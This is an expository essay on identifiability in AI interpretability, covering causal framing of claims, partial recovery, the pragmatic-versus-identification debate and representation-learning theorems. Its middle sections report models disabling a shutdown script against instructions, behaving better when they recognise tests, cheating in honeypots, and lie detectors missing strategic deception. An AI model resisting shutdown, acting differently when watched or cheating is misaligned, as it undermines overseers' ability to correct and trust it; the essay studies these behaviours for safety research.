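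Under Christiano and colleagues' demanding standard, a training strategy fails if they can describe one plausible situation where it goes wrong. They show that the training data don't determine the reporter, but they say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the intended reporter. A developer who accepted some risk could try the strategy and test it on staged thefts, but those tests wouldn't show how the reporter behaves when the tampering is too clever for people to stage.

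### Stating what a method is meant to recover

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) shows that naming a variable isn't enough. Joshi and colleagues propose that every interpretability claim should specify the estimand, the interventions and the equivalence class. Under this proposal, a researcher who finds that adding a vector to a model's activations makes it more honest would need to specify all three when reporting the result.

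The estimand might be how much the share of false statements changes when the researcher adds αv at a certain layer, for a given set of prompts and strength α. This is much narrower than the claim that v is the honesty direction, and an experiment can measure it directly.

The interventions are the changes the researcher can make, in this case adding multiples of v. Joshi and colleagues also consider changes to prompts, learned features and the model's weights. The available interventions limit what anyone can discover. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody could tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but anyone with a magnet could.

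The equivalence class contains every hypothesis that fits the results of those interventions. The vector might represent honesty alone, but if the honest examples used to find it were also more formal than the dishonest ones, it might represent formality or a mixture of the two. To tell these hypotheses apart, the researcher would need honest answers in casual language and dishonest ones in formal language.

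That last step makes the framework useful in practice, because different faults have different remedies. A researcher who cites a probe's accuracy to show that a model uses a concept has the wrong kind of evidence and needs an intervention. Other evidence is of the right kind but fits several answers, and the researcher then needs more varied data, different interventions or an explicit assumption. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers who know which assumption a result depends on can also tell what to check before deployment and what sort of failure to expect if the assumption doesn't hold. They make the same point against researchers who would judge a method only by whether it works.

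### How much recovery a task needs

Joshi and colleagues' suggestions for how much recovery each task needs, listed earlier, follow from what the task has to do.

| Task | Minimal recovery | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine: up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift | A flat boundary between two classes stays flat |
| Steering | Blockwise | A concept may be spread over several dimensions |
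| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | The edit has to change one item and leave the others alone |

Classification is the least demanding task, as a small example shows. Let t be the degree to which a model takes a statement to be false, and let m be a number representing the statement's topic. Suppose a method returns the mixed coordinates x = t + m and y = m. When t = 3 and m = 2, the method gives x = 5 and y = 2. A classifier can recover t as x − y, which is 3, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever t exceeds 2 will work on the mixed coordinates.

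Steering with the same coordinates can go wrong. The classifier's weights are +1 on x and −1 on y, so an engineer might try to increase t by moving in that direction, to x = 6 and y = 1. This raises t from 3 to 5, but it also lowers m from 2 to 1, which changes the topic. Increasing x alone would have raised t without changing the topic. To choose that move, the engineer has to know which changes leave the topic fixed, and block recovery would provide this by separating t from m.

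This is encouraging for the smaller goal, because raising an alarm is one of the main uses a safety team would have for a recovered variable, and it needs only the weakest recovery. But the monitor still has to learn the weights +1 and −1 from labelled examples. For a variable like t, those labels must mark what the model takes to be false, and ELK is hard because people can't supply reliable labels in the cases that matter most. Weak recovery requires fewer assumptions about the network but depends more on reliable labels.

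Joshi and colleagues propose these pairings but don't derive them from a theorem. They ask whether researchers could train representations to provide exactly the degree of identifiability that a task needs.

### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Recovering fewer variables gives readers more reason to trust a result only if they can see which assumptions it depends on and how strong the claim is. Joshi and colleagues could score 185 of the 186 claims in their audit, mentioned earlier. Of these, 76 used language one rung above the evidence on Pearl's ladder and 23 used language two rungs above, or 53.5% in total. Typical one-rung gaps came from describing an intervention experiment as finding "the circuit", and typical two-rung gaps from reporting a probe's success as showing that the model "encodes" something.

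Short abstracts don't seem to be the cause, since the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere. The rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at an average of 64%, and lowest in applied papers, at 35%.

The rate of gaps depends heavily on how the claims' wording is read. When Joshi and colleagues excused gaps that came only from conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47%. When they reran the same language model through an automated procedure, it flagged a gap in only 41.9% of claims. Seven language models' ratings of claim strength agreed only moderately, below the threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The audit also counted hedged phrases such as "may encode" as unhedged, because it was meant to measure what a hurried reader might take away. Joshi and colleagues state that the figures aren't evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. Several groups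 had replicated the results of one of the papers with overstated language.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) uses the slogan "Validation is not identification". A validation score records the result of an intervention, while an identification assumption explains why that result should single out one mechanism. For example, treating the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, described earlier, as *the* circuit for the task requires assuming that it contains every pathway involved, that copying activations doesn't switch on a dormant parallel pathway, and that the score captures the behaviour of interest. A high score doesn't test the first two assumptions.

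Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five used a validation score in place of the missing argument. Only two papers clearly separated validation from identification, and the main purpose of both was to criticise existing methods.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people judging each one. They again report that no paper had a dedicated section on assumptions, and that 19 to 26 papers, depending on how they resolved disagreements, used a validation score in place of an argument. This larger audit adds less than it seems to, because the judges saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the body of a paper. The evidence that such sections are missing therefore comes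 mainly from the original ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and one person coded.

Their proposal doesn't depend on the exact count. They ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether a claim is causal;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- for each core assumption, test it, show how sensitive the conclusions are to it, or say what finding would count against it;
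- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Economists have long followed a similar convention. It gives them specific assumptions to argue over, though it hasn't ended their disputes about causes. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might respond with boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions with real content.

### Asking fewer questions or choosing a coarser target

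Researchers can aim for less than a full explanation in two ways. Testing an explanation on fewer questions can reduce identifiability, because more explanations may fit. Keeping all the evidence but asking for a less detailed answer can improve it, because explanations that differ only in detail then count as the same answer. The two-pathway network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is small enough to show the difference exactly.

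In that network, the nodes A and B each copy the input X, and the output is Y = A OR B. Three circuits are consistent with observation alone: {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Each circuit keeps the nodes in its set and fixes any other node at 0.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* scores a circuit by its average error over a chosen set of queries. Suppose X is 1 half the time and five queries have equal weight: observing the network, setting A to 0, setting A to 1, setting B to 0 and setting B to 1. The error on each query is the probability that the circuit's output differs from the network's. Intervening on a node outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output.

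| Query | Network's output | Error of {A} | Error of {B} | Error of {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

When A is set to 0, circuit {A} outputs 0 whatever the input, but the real network still outputs X because B carries the signal. The two disagree whenever X is 1, which is half the time. Circuit {A} makes another error of the same size when B is set to 1, so its average error is (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2. Circuit {B} has the same average error by symmetry, and only {A, B} has no error.

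If we keep only the queries "observe" and "set A to 1", {B} still fails but {A} passes, so two circuits fit. If we keep only "observe", all three fit. Removing a query can never shrink the set of perfect explanations, because an explanation that answers five queries correctly also answers any two of them correctly. So researchers aiming for partial recovery can't make an explanation identifiable by testing it on fewer queries.

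The result assumes that at least one candidate is exactly right. Suppose a researcher considers only {A} and {B}. Across all five queries, the two tie with an error of 0.2 each, which suggests that something is missing. If the researcher asks only "observe" and "set A to 1", {A} has no error and {B} has an average error of 0.25. With fewer queries, {A} is the unique winner even though it is the wrong explanation, and there is no longer a tie to warn the researcher.

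Researchers often don't need to know which circuit is right, only the answer to some question about it. The evidence determines that answer if it is the same for every circuit that fits the evidence. For example, the output tracks X in all three circuits, so observation is enough to establish that it does, even though the mechanism remains unknown.

The question "Does disabling A stop the behaviour?" is just as simple to state, but observation doesn't answer it. Disabling A stops the behaviour if the circuit is {A}, but not if it is {B} or {A, B}. This may be the question that matters for safety if the behaviour is harmful and an engineer plans to remove it by deleting A.

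One experiment is enough to determine whether disabling A stops the behaviour. When we set A to 0, the network still outputs X, which rules out {A}. Under both remaining circuits, disabling A doesn't stop the behaviour, so we know the answer without knowing which circuit is right, as partial recovery is supposed to allow. But we can't tell from the same experiment whether disabling B would work, since it would under {B} but not under {A, B}. To find out, we would have to set B to 0 as well.

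This would be harder in a large model than in the example. A backup pathway might operate only on some prompts, so disabling a component on a thousand test prompts would answer the question only for those prompts. Extending the answer to all prompts would require assuming something about the untested ones.

Another option is to make the description coarser. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that causal abstraction, which describes a network in terms of higher-level variables, could absorb redundant pathways into a single variable. In the small network, we could define M = A OR B and say that X determines M and M determines Y. We then don't have to choose between A and B, and setting M to 0 stops the behaviour. But an engineer has to set both A and B to 0 to do this, and so still needs a complete list of the nodes that make up M.

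*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a model as interpretable if translating its variables into human terms and then reasoning gives the same result as letting the model compute first and translating afterwards. If the two results agree only on a subset, the model still counts as partially interpretable. Even then, checking every possible input is infeasible for all but the smallest systems. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. A claim about one variable across all inputs therefore has to rest on a proof or an assumption, just as a claim about the whole mechanism would.

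## The case for judging methods by usefulness alone

Some researchers would judge an interpretability method by its success at well-chosen tasks. They don't think it has to find the only correct description of the model, so they would not demand proof that it has. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nanda leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, which used to aim for complete reverse engineering. The team now treats reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and would judge it too by its results on practical tasks.

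### How to choose a task

Safety researchers mostly care about future models, which they can't study yet. Google DeepMind's team therefore pairs a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI safe, with a proxy task that researchers can measure on a current model to track their progress. For example, the North Star might be to stop models from acting differently when someone is testing them. A suitable proxy task is to find a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and then suppress the difference.

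A good proxy task is one where success would convince you that you are closer to the larger goal. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only after those fail.

Reconstruction error did badly by this criterion. In 2024 the team worked on sparse autoencoders, hoping to break any activation into readable parts, and measured progress by the error at a given level of sparsity. New designs lowered the error, but the team couldn't work out what that meant. Zero error seemed out of reach, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. The earlier objection was that different coordinates can have the same error. This one would apply even if the coordinates were unique, because the error doesn't show what researchers can do with them.

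Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted, for instance, that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. The team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

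### The role of understanding

A task can test understanding, so judging methods by tasks doesn't mean giving up on it. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others, who didn't know the goal, to find it. Google DeepMind considers this a good proxy task but far from perfect. The searchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could be enough to find the goal.

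Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to make a prediction. One team studied Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it solved maths problems in a setting where it would be shut down before it finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. If so, a prompt that gave the shutdown absolute priority should have fixed the behaviour. The model always complied when given that prompt, and the team stopped there without examining any activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

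The team suspects that networks have some legible structure behind their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It is willing to ignore the tail or bound its effects. This resembles partial recovery, except that partial recovery also requires researchers to state what ambiguity remains.

One commenter on the essay objected that planning research around its expected payoff steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks curiosity-driven work already gets more than its share of effort, because most researchers enjoy it.

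### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that mechanistic interpretability has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. They blame a flawed founding assumption, roughly that people can understand a system as complex as a large model by working up from its smallest parts. They also note that Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until then their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability.

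Google DeepMind's team thought that sparse autoencoders didn't justify the field's level of investment, but it credited interpretability with real discoveries, such as evidence that models plan ahead and represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim of failure therefore seems too strong, even if complete reverse engineering remains far off.

Hendrycks favours representation engineering, which works from the top down. Researchers start with a concept, such as honesty, and write two sets of prompts that differ in that concept. They record the model's activations on both sets and look for a direction that separates the two. They can use this direction to read the concept in new cases, or to steer the model, without knowing how the network computes the concept. The result depends heavily on how well the prompts isolate the concept, as with the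 earlier honesty vector that might also represent formality.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used such directions in its safety assessments. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, logging is off for maintenance, and the model could use that time to delete files that reveal its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on knowing that it was being watched.

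The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activations and repeated the tests.

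| Test | Remarks about testing, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced how often the model remarked on testing. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features had a smaller effect on the remarks and produced no misaligned actions. Without steering, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests.

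Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested, but that the model had also genuinely improved. The company recommended making such internal audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

Google DeepMind overstates the result when it presents the case as a success for pragmatism, in which steering revealed that the model misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%. The 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions on one of the tests, and most directions gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the experiment determines how often the model misbehaves when researchers subtract a particular direction, but not how often it would misbehave if it believed the situation was real.

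Another possible explanation is that a direction mixes test awareness with ethical behaviour, so subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but says it can't rule it out. The random features are only a partial check, since the researchers matched their strength to the other features and not to the directions from prompt pairs. According to Google DeepMind, a direction from a prompt pair worked best.

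Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering. The researchers tested whether four of the features could predict which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the predictions were better than chance but weak. The features therefore explain at most a small part of the variation in behaviour.

The ambiguity affects the decision the experiment was meant to inform. If the directions represent only test awareness, the perfect score on the honeypots was misleading and Anthropic needed more realistic tests. If they also carry the model's ethical behaviour, the score might have been accurate.

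### Reading awareness in later models

For Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in 2026, Anthropic tried to detect the model's awareness of being tested as well as suppress it. The main tool was an activation verbaliser, which turns an activation into a short written description. Researchers removed simulated conversations that mentioned testing, applied the verbaliser just before each of the model's replies in the rest, and graded the descriptions. They found no sign of test awareness in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. In most of the clear cases, the model didn't mention testing. In transcripts of real coding work inside the company, seven of about 2,700 replies (roughly 0.3%) showed awareness.

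The gap between 7.6% and 0.3% suggests the verbaliser responds to something about tests. But the simulated conversations were also more dramatic than ordinary coding, and Anthropic notes that real high-stakes work might produce more false alarms. A second tool, a probe made from pairs of prompts, agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of the two must be a poor measure of test awareness. The researchers put more trust in the cases that both tools flagged.

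The researchers also suppressed three test-related directions in an early version of the model. As controls, they used directions from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These are a better comparison than random features because the researchers made them in much the same way as the test-related directions. Suppressing the test-related directions made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and overall misbehaviour stayed below that of two earlier models without steering.

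Test awareness has since become more common. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a judge rated 43% of audit transcripts as showing test awareness linked to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company's report gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the test results.

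### What success on a proxy task can show

Joshi and colleagues agree with the pragmatists that low reconstruction error is poor evidence about what a model has learned. But they object that success on a proxy task is evidence about new conditions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy task and fail under those conditions. They argue that the pragmatic criterion therefore "implicitly assumes what it seeks to avoid", namely identification.

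Google DeepMind illustrates the danger with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Suppose a detector is equally likely to track deception, track only admissions, or track nothing useful. Suppose also that it passes the benchmark 90% of the time in the first two cases and never in the third. A pass then raises the probability that it tracks deception from a third to a half.

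Success on the benchmark therefore provides some evidence. But if the two remaining hypotheses predict the same results on every case of this kind, further cases can't raise the probability of either above a half. Similarly, more measurements of a + b don't help determine a.

Now suppose we test the detector on lies that contain no admissions. It still passes 90% of the time if it tracks deception, but only 10% of the time if it tracks admissions. A pass therefore raises the probability that it tracks deception from 50% to 90%. The pragmatists' best answer to Joshi and colleagues is that a well-chosen test on new data can separate the explanations without a theorem. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from what they care about, and to try other distributions.

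A theorem wouldn't remove the need for such tests either, because its assumptions might not hold for a real model. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing partly addresses the problem. They say their framework complements testing by indicating which changes in conditions are likely to cause failure, but they haven't yet shown that it can predict failures.

The pragmatists' answer works only if someone thinks of the right test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's essay, criticizes the essay for not explaining how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. In the example, nobody would collect lies without admissions unless they already suspected that the detector relied on admissions. An identifiability analysis could raise that suspicion by checking which properties always varied together in the data.

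Test awareness is an especially hard case because a model may recognise any new test as a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often two Claude models cheated in a honeypot. Adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and concerns one line in one environment. If it holds more widely, a model could do well on many varied tests merely because it recognises them as tests. However, peralice discovered the problem by adding a sentence to a prompt, which is the sort of quick stress test that pragmatists recommend.

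Pragmatists can also build models for which they know the right answer. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several models to act differently under evaluation. Researchers can then check whether suppressing test awareness makes such a model behave as it does in normal use. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments lacked this ground truth. However, a behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model may work differently from one that arose by itself.

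### Where the two views make different predictions

When several methods do equally well on the available tasks, a strict pragmatist would choose the simplest one. Someone who cares about identifiability would expect the methods to diverge once conditions change, if they have picked up different variables that happened to vary together in the tests.

The work on Sonnet 4.5 is an example. According to Google DeepMind, several directions completely stopped the model from remarking on tests without making it more likely to blackmail, while others stopped the remarks and also made blackmail more likely. Anyone who judged the directions only by the model's remarks would have considered them equally good. Anthropic's researchers saw the difference because they also measured blackmail. But they couldn't pick the direction that caused the most blackmail, because they were trying to find out the true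 rate of misbehaviour.

The two views also differ on how to predict which methods will work on future models. Google DeepMind regards success on a good current proxy as one of the best available predictors. Joshi and colleagues' argument implies that a method will transfer only if the conditions that made it work still hold. For example, suppose researchers derive a direction for test awareness from prompts about fictional scenarios. It may work on a model that represents tests and fiction in much the same way, but a later model might represent them separately. Subtracting the direction would then make the later model treat stories as real while leaving its awareness of tests intact.

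Researchers could compare the two views on models whose behaviour is known to depend on the test. They would first record which methods should fail according to an identifiability analysis, and under what changes in conditions. They would then make a second set of predictions from the methods' scores on a broad range of tasks. If the scores predicted the failures just as well, the identifiability analysis would add little to a good set of tests. The analysis would be worth doing if methods with equal scores failed under the conditions it predicted.

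## Can chosen variables be identified when the rest cannot?

An identifiability analysis must establish which variables the evidence determines in order to predict where a method will fail. Most theorems on this subject come from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the hidden causes of complex data. They usually assume that unobserved latent variables z produce the data x through an unknown mixing function f, so that x = f(z). For a photograph, z might describe the objects and the lighting, and x would be the pixels. For a language model, x can be its activations.

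### Why unlabelled data are not enough

If f can be any nonlinear function, unlabelled data cannot determine the latent variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999 for independent latent variables, and Locatello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about methods that try to separate the factors behind images.

A small example shows why more data would not help. Suppose a model generates data by applying f to z₁ and z₂, which are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution. Their joint probability density depends only on distance from the origin. If we rotate each circle around the origin by 90 degrees times its radius, the point (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), and (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0). Every point stays on its circle, so the new coordinates u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as the old ones and are also independent. A second model can start from u, undo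 the rotation and apply f. It generates data with exactly the same distribution as the first model's, although u₁ is a complicated mixture of z₁ and z₂.

The construction also works for other continuous distributions, because one can stretch each variable until it follows a bell curve, rotate the circles, and then undo the stretching. If f is linear, however, requiring the recovered variables to be independent determines them up to order and scale, as long as no more than one of them follows a bell curve.

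No method can recover the latent variables for every possible f from unlabelled data alone. Researchers can make progress by restricting f or collecting more structured data, and several of the resulting theorems give conditions under which some variables can be recovered without the rest.

### Data that share some variables and not others

Developers often train image models on pairs of images made by cropping or recolouring the same photograph in two different ways. They train the model to give both versions nearly the same representation. They also train it to push the representations of different photographs apart, since otherwise it could map every image to the same point.

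von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, split z into the content c, which both versions share, and the style, which may change. They prove that, for a smooth and invertible f and under some further conditions, this kind of training recovers the content as a block. The learned representation is ĉ = h(c), where h is some invertible function. The content variables may be mixed with each other but not with the style. The variables don't have to be independent, and the content may even influence the style.

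Intuitively, a representation that is the same for both versions of a photograph can't depend on anything that changed between them. If it also spreads different photographs as far apart as possible, it can't discard anything that stayed the same.

An investigator could try this on a language model with pairs of prompts that share the variable of interest. But anything else that stays fixed within every pair also counts as content. If the investigator rewrites each false statement in a new tone but keeps its topic, the recovered block will contain the topic as well. To isolate the model's attitude to a statement, the investigator would have to vary everything else within the pairs and know that the attitude had not changed.

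In *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026) note that the result on photographs also requires the same f for both versions. They consider different kinds of data, such as a brain scan and a blood test that both reflect inflammation, and recover each variable separately. This requires stronger assumptions. For example, the causal links between the variables must be sparse, and each kind of data must share no structure with at least one other kind.

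*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong et al., 2022) uses data from several domains, such as street scenes from different cities, and doesn't need matched pairs. It assumes that the distributions of a few latent variables change between domains while the rest stay the same, and it gives conditions under which the two groups can be separated. The method can't isolate a variable whose distribution never changes, so it suits an investigator who can find or create domains that differ in the variable of interest.

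### Concepts as directions

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) narrow the target further in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. They define a simple concept as a direction a in the space of latent variables. The projection of a latent vector z onto a, written ⟨a, z⟩, measures how strongly the concept is present. If a stands for redness, the latent vectors of all images with the same redness b lie on one flat surface, the affine subspace ⟨a, z⟩ = b. Several directions can define a more complex concept, such as "small and dark red".

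The investigator starts with a base dataset and filters it in several ways, for example by keeping images that are about as red as some chosen level b. The filter is imperfect. Its chance of keeping an image follows a bell curve with variance σ² around b. Rajendran and colleagues then compare how common each image is in the filtered and base datasets. The unknown base distribution cancels, which leaves

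log ratio = −⟨a, z⟩²/(2σ²) + b⟨a, z⟩/σ² + constant.

For σ² = 1 and b = 3, an image with ⟨a, z⟩ = 2 has a log ratio of −2 + 6 = 4, plus the constant. Nothing else about the image affects the ratio. One filtered dataset is not enough to determine ⟨a, z⟩, because an image with ⟨a, z⟩ = 4 has the same log ratio: −8 + 12 = 4, plus the constant. Datasets filtered at other levels or by other concepts can remove the ambiguity.

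The cancellation lets partial recovery use far fewer datasets than full recovery. Typically, n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts, however many latent variables there are. Recovering five concepts in a system with 1,000 latent variables would typically take seven datasets, whereas most earlier theorems would need about 1,000. Each concept's value is recovered up to order, scale and a constant shift. The result requires that the directions be linearly independent and that, for any two concepts, some dataset is filtered by the first but not the second. In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight latent variables, the recovered values had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

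Rajendran and colleagues also tried their ideas on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. They assumed that the model already represented truthfulness as a direction, so the experiment did not test the theorem. Their steering method raised the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 29.5%. The best existing steering vector they tried reached 28.8%.

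The theorem doesn't require the investigator to know which concepts each dataset was filtered by. But the datasets still have to be filtered, and nobody has a reliable filter for a concept like "the model takes this statement to be false".

### Comparing classes

Labels for whole classes of data are easier to obtain than labels for concepts. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) illustrates its approach with sharks and turtles. Sharks are predators with sleek bodies, turtles have shells, and both live in the ocean. Under the theorem's conditions, comparing the two classes separates the concepts found only in sharks (predator and sleek body) from the turtle's concepts (shell and ocean). The comparison may leave "predator" mixed with "sleek body", but a third class with only one of the two would separate them.

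This guarantee is local, so it can hold for concepts that differ between some classes even if other concepts vary too little to be recovered. Zheng, Xie and Zhang contrast this with earlier theorems, most of which give no guarantee for any concept if their conditions fail for some.

The conditions are still substantial. The function f must be smooth and invertible, the links between classes and concepts must be as sparse as possible, and the concepts must be independent of each other within each class. For example, wings and feathers are correlated across animals, but the theory assumes they are independent among birds.

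For a language model, the classes might be honest and dishonest answers. If only the dishonest answers are formal, the theorem allows a method to return a mixture of dishonesty and formality. The data would therefore need the same variety as for the honesty vector discussed earlier.

### Sparse changes between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies identifiability theory directly to language models. The method uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. For example, one text might describe a round frame that is pretty, pink and matte, and the other a round frame that is ugly, grey and metallic, so that three concepts change while the object and its shape stay the same. A sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between the two texts' activations and represents it with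 as few changes as possible.

The method assumes that activations are a linear function of concepts, z = Ac. For each pair of texts, subtracting one activation from the other removes every concept the texts share, so the method has to explain only the concepts that vary within pairs. A model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, but the number that vary within pairs can't exceed the number of dimensions.

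With a preference for sparse changes, and under further conditions, the autoencoder recovers each varying concept up to order and scale. Without that preference, it recovers the changes only up to an invertible linear map, the weakest of the three degrees described earlier. Suppose one pair of texts changes two concepts by (2, 0) and another pair changes them by (0, 3). Each change has one nonzero entry in the true coordinates, but if we replace the coordinates with their sum and difference, the changes become (2, 2) and (3, −3), with two nonzero entries each. Choosing the sparser description therefore identifies the true concepts.

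This fails if the concepts always change together. Taking sums and differences turns the changes (2, 3) and (1, 4) into (5, −1) and (5, −3), so every change has two nonzero entries in both descriptions. The theorem therefore requires that, for any two varying concepts, the first changes while the second stays fixed in some pairs. It also sets the limit on sparsity at the true average number of changes, which an investigator would not normally know.

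Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The table gives the mean correlation between what each method recovered and the concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match. GemmaScope is a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders for Gemma models.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe with labels |
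|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The method has a large advantage on correlated concepts in a single-word dataset built to suit the theory. On the four real-world datasets, which include those most relevant to safety, a probe with access to labels does better than the method, and on refusal the method barely improves on GemmaScope. This may be because the real-world datasets don't meet the theorem's conditions or have too few examples.

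The theorem assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many coordinates as there are varying concepts. With more coordinates, the match with the true concepts fell substantially but steering became more accurate, so better identification does not guarantee better steering. However, a vector for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

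*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends sparse autoencoders to concepts that influence each other over time, with guarantees tested on synthetic data.

### Recovering the variables that a task depends on

In all these approaches, the structure of the data determines which variables a method can recover. A safety team would prefer to choose the variables by their purpose. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) aim to recover the latent variables that a given task depends on. For a self-driving car, these include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their colours.

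The paper first identifies which moments in a sequence belong to which task, since tasks may overlap, stop and resume. It treats a task as a joint result of the steps that serve it, so two of these steps become statistically dependent once the result is known. For example, if two numbers add up to 10 and one is 4, the other must be 6. The test holds the task and the neighbouring steps fixed so that no influence can pass along the sequence. Any dependence that remains between two steps shows that both serve the task. Repeating the test for every task and every pair of segments shows when each task is active throughout the sequence.

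The second part of the paper concerns the variables within a single moment. Let g = u(z) be the outcome of a task. A latent variable is relevant if changing it can change g, meaning that the derivative of g with respect to that variable is nonzero somewhere. The Jacobian J collects these derivatives, with a row for each task and a column for each variable, and its support is the set of positions where they are nonzero. If g = z₁² + z₂ and a third variable z₃ has no effect, the row is (2z₁, 1, 0) and its support is the first two positions.

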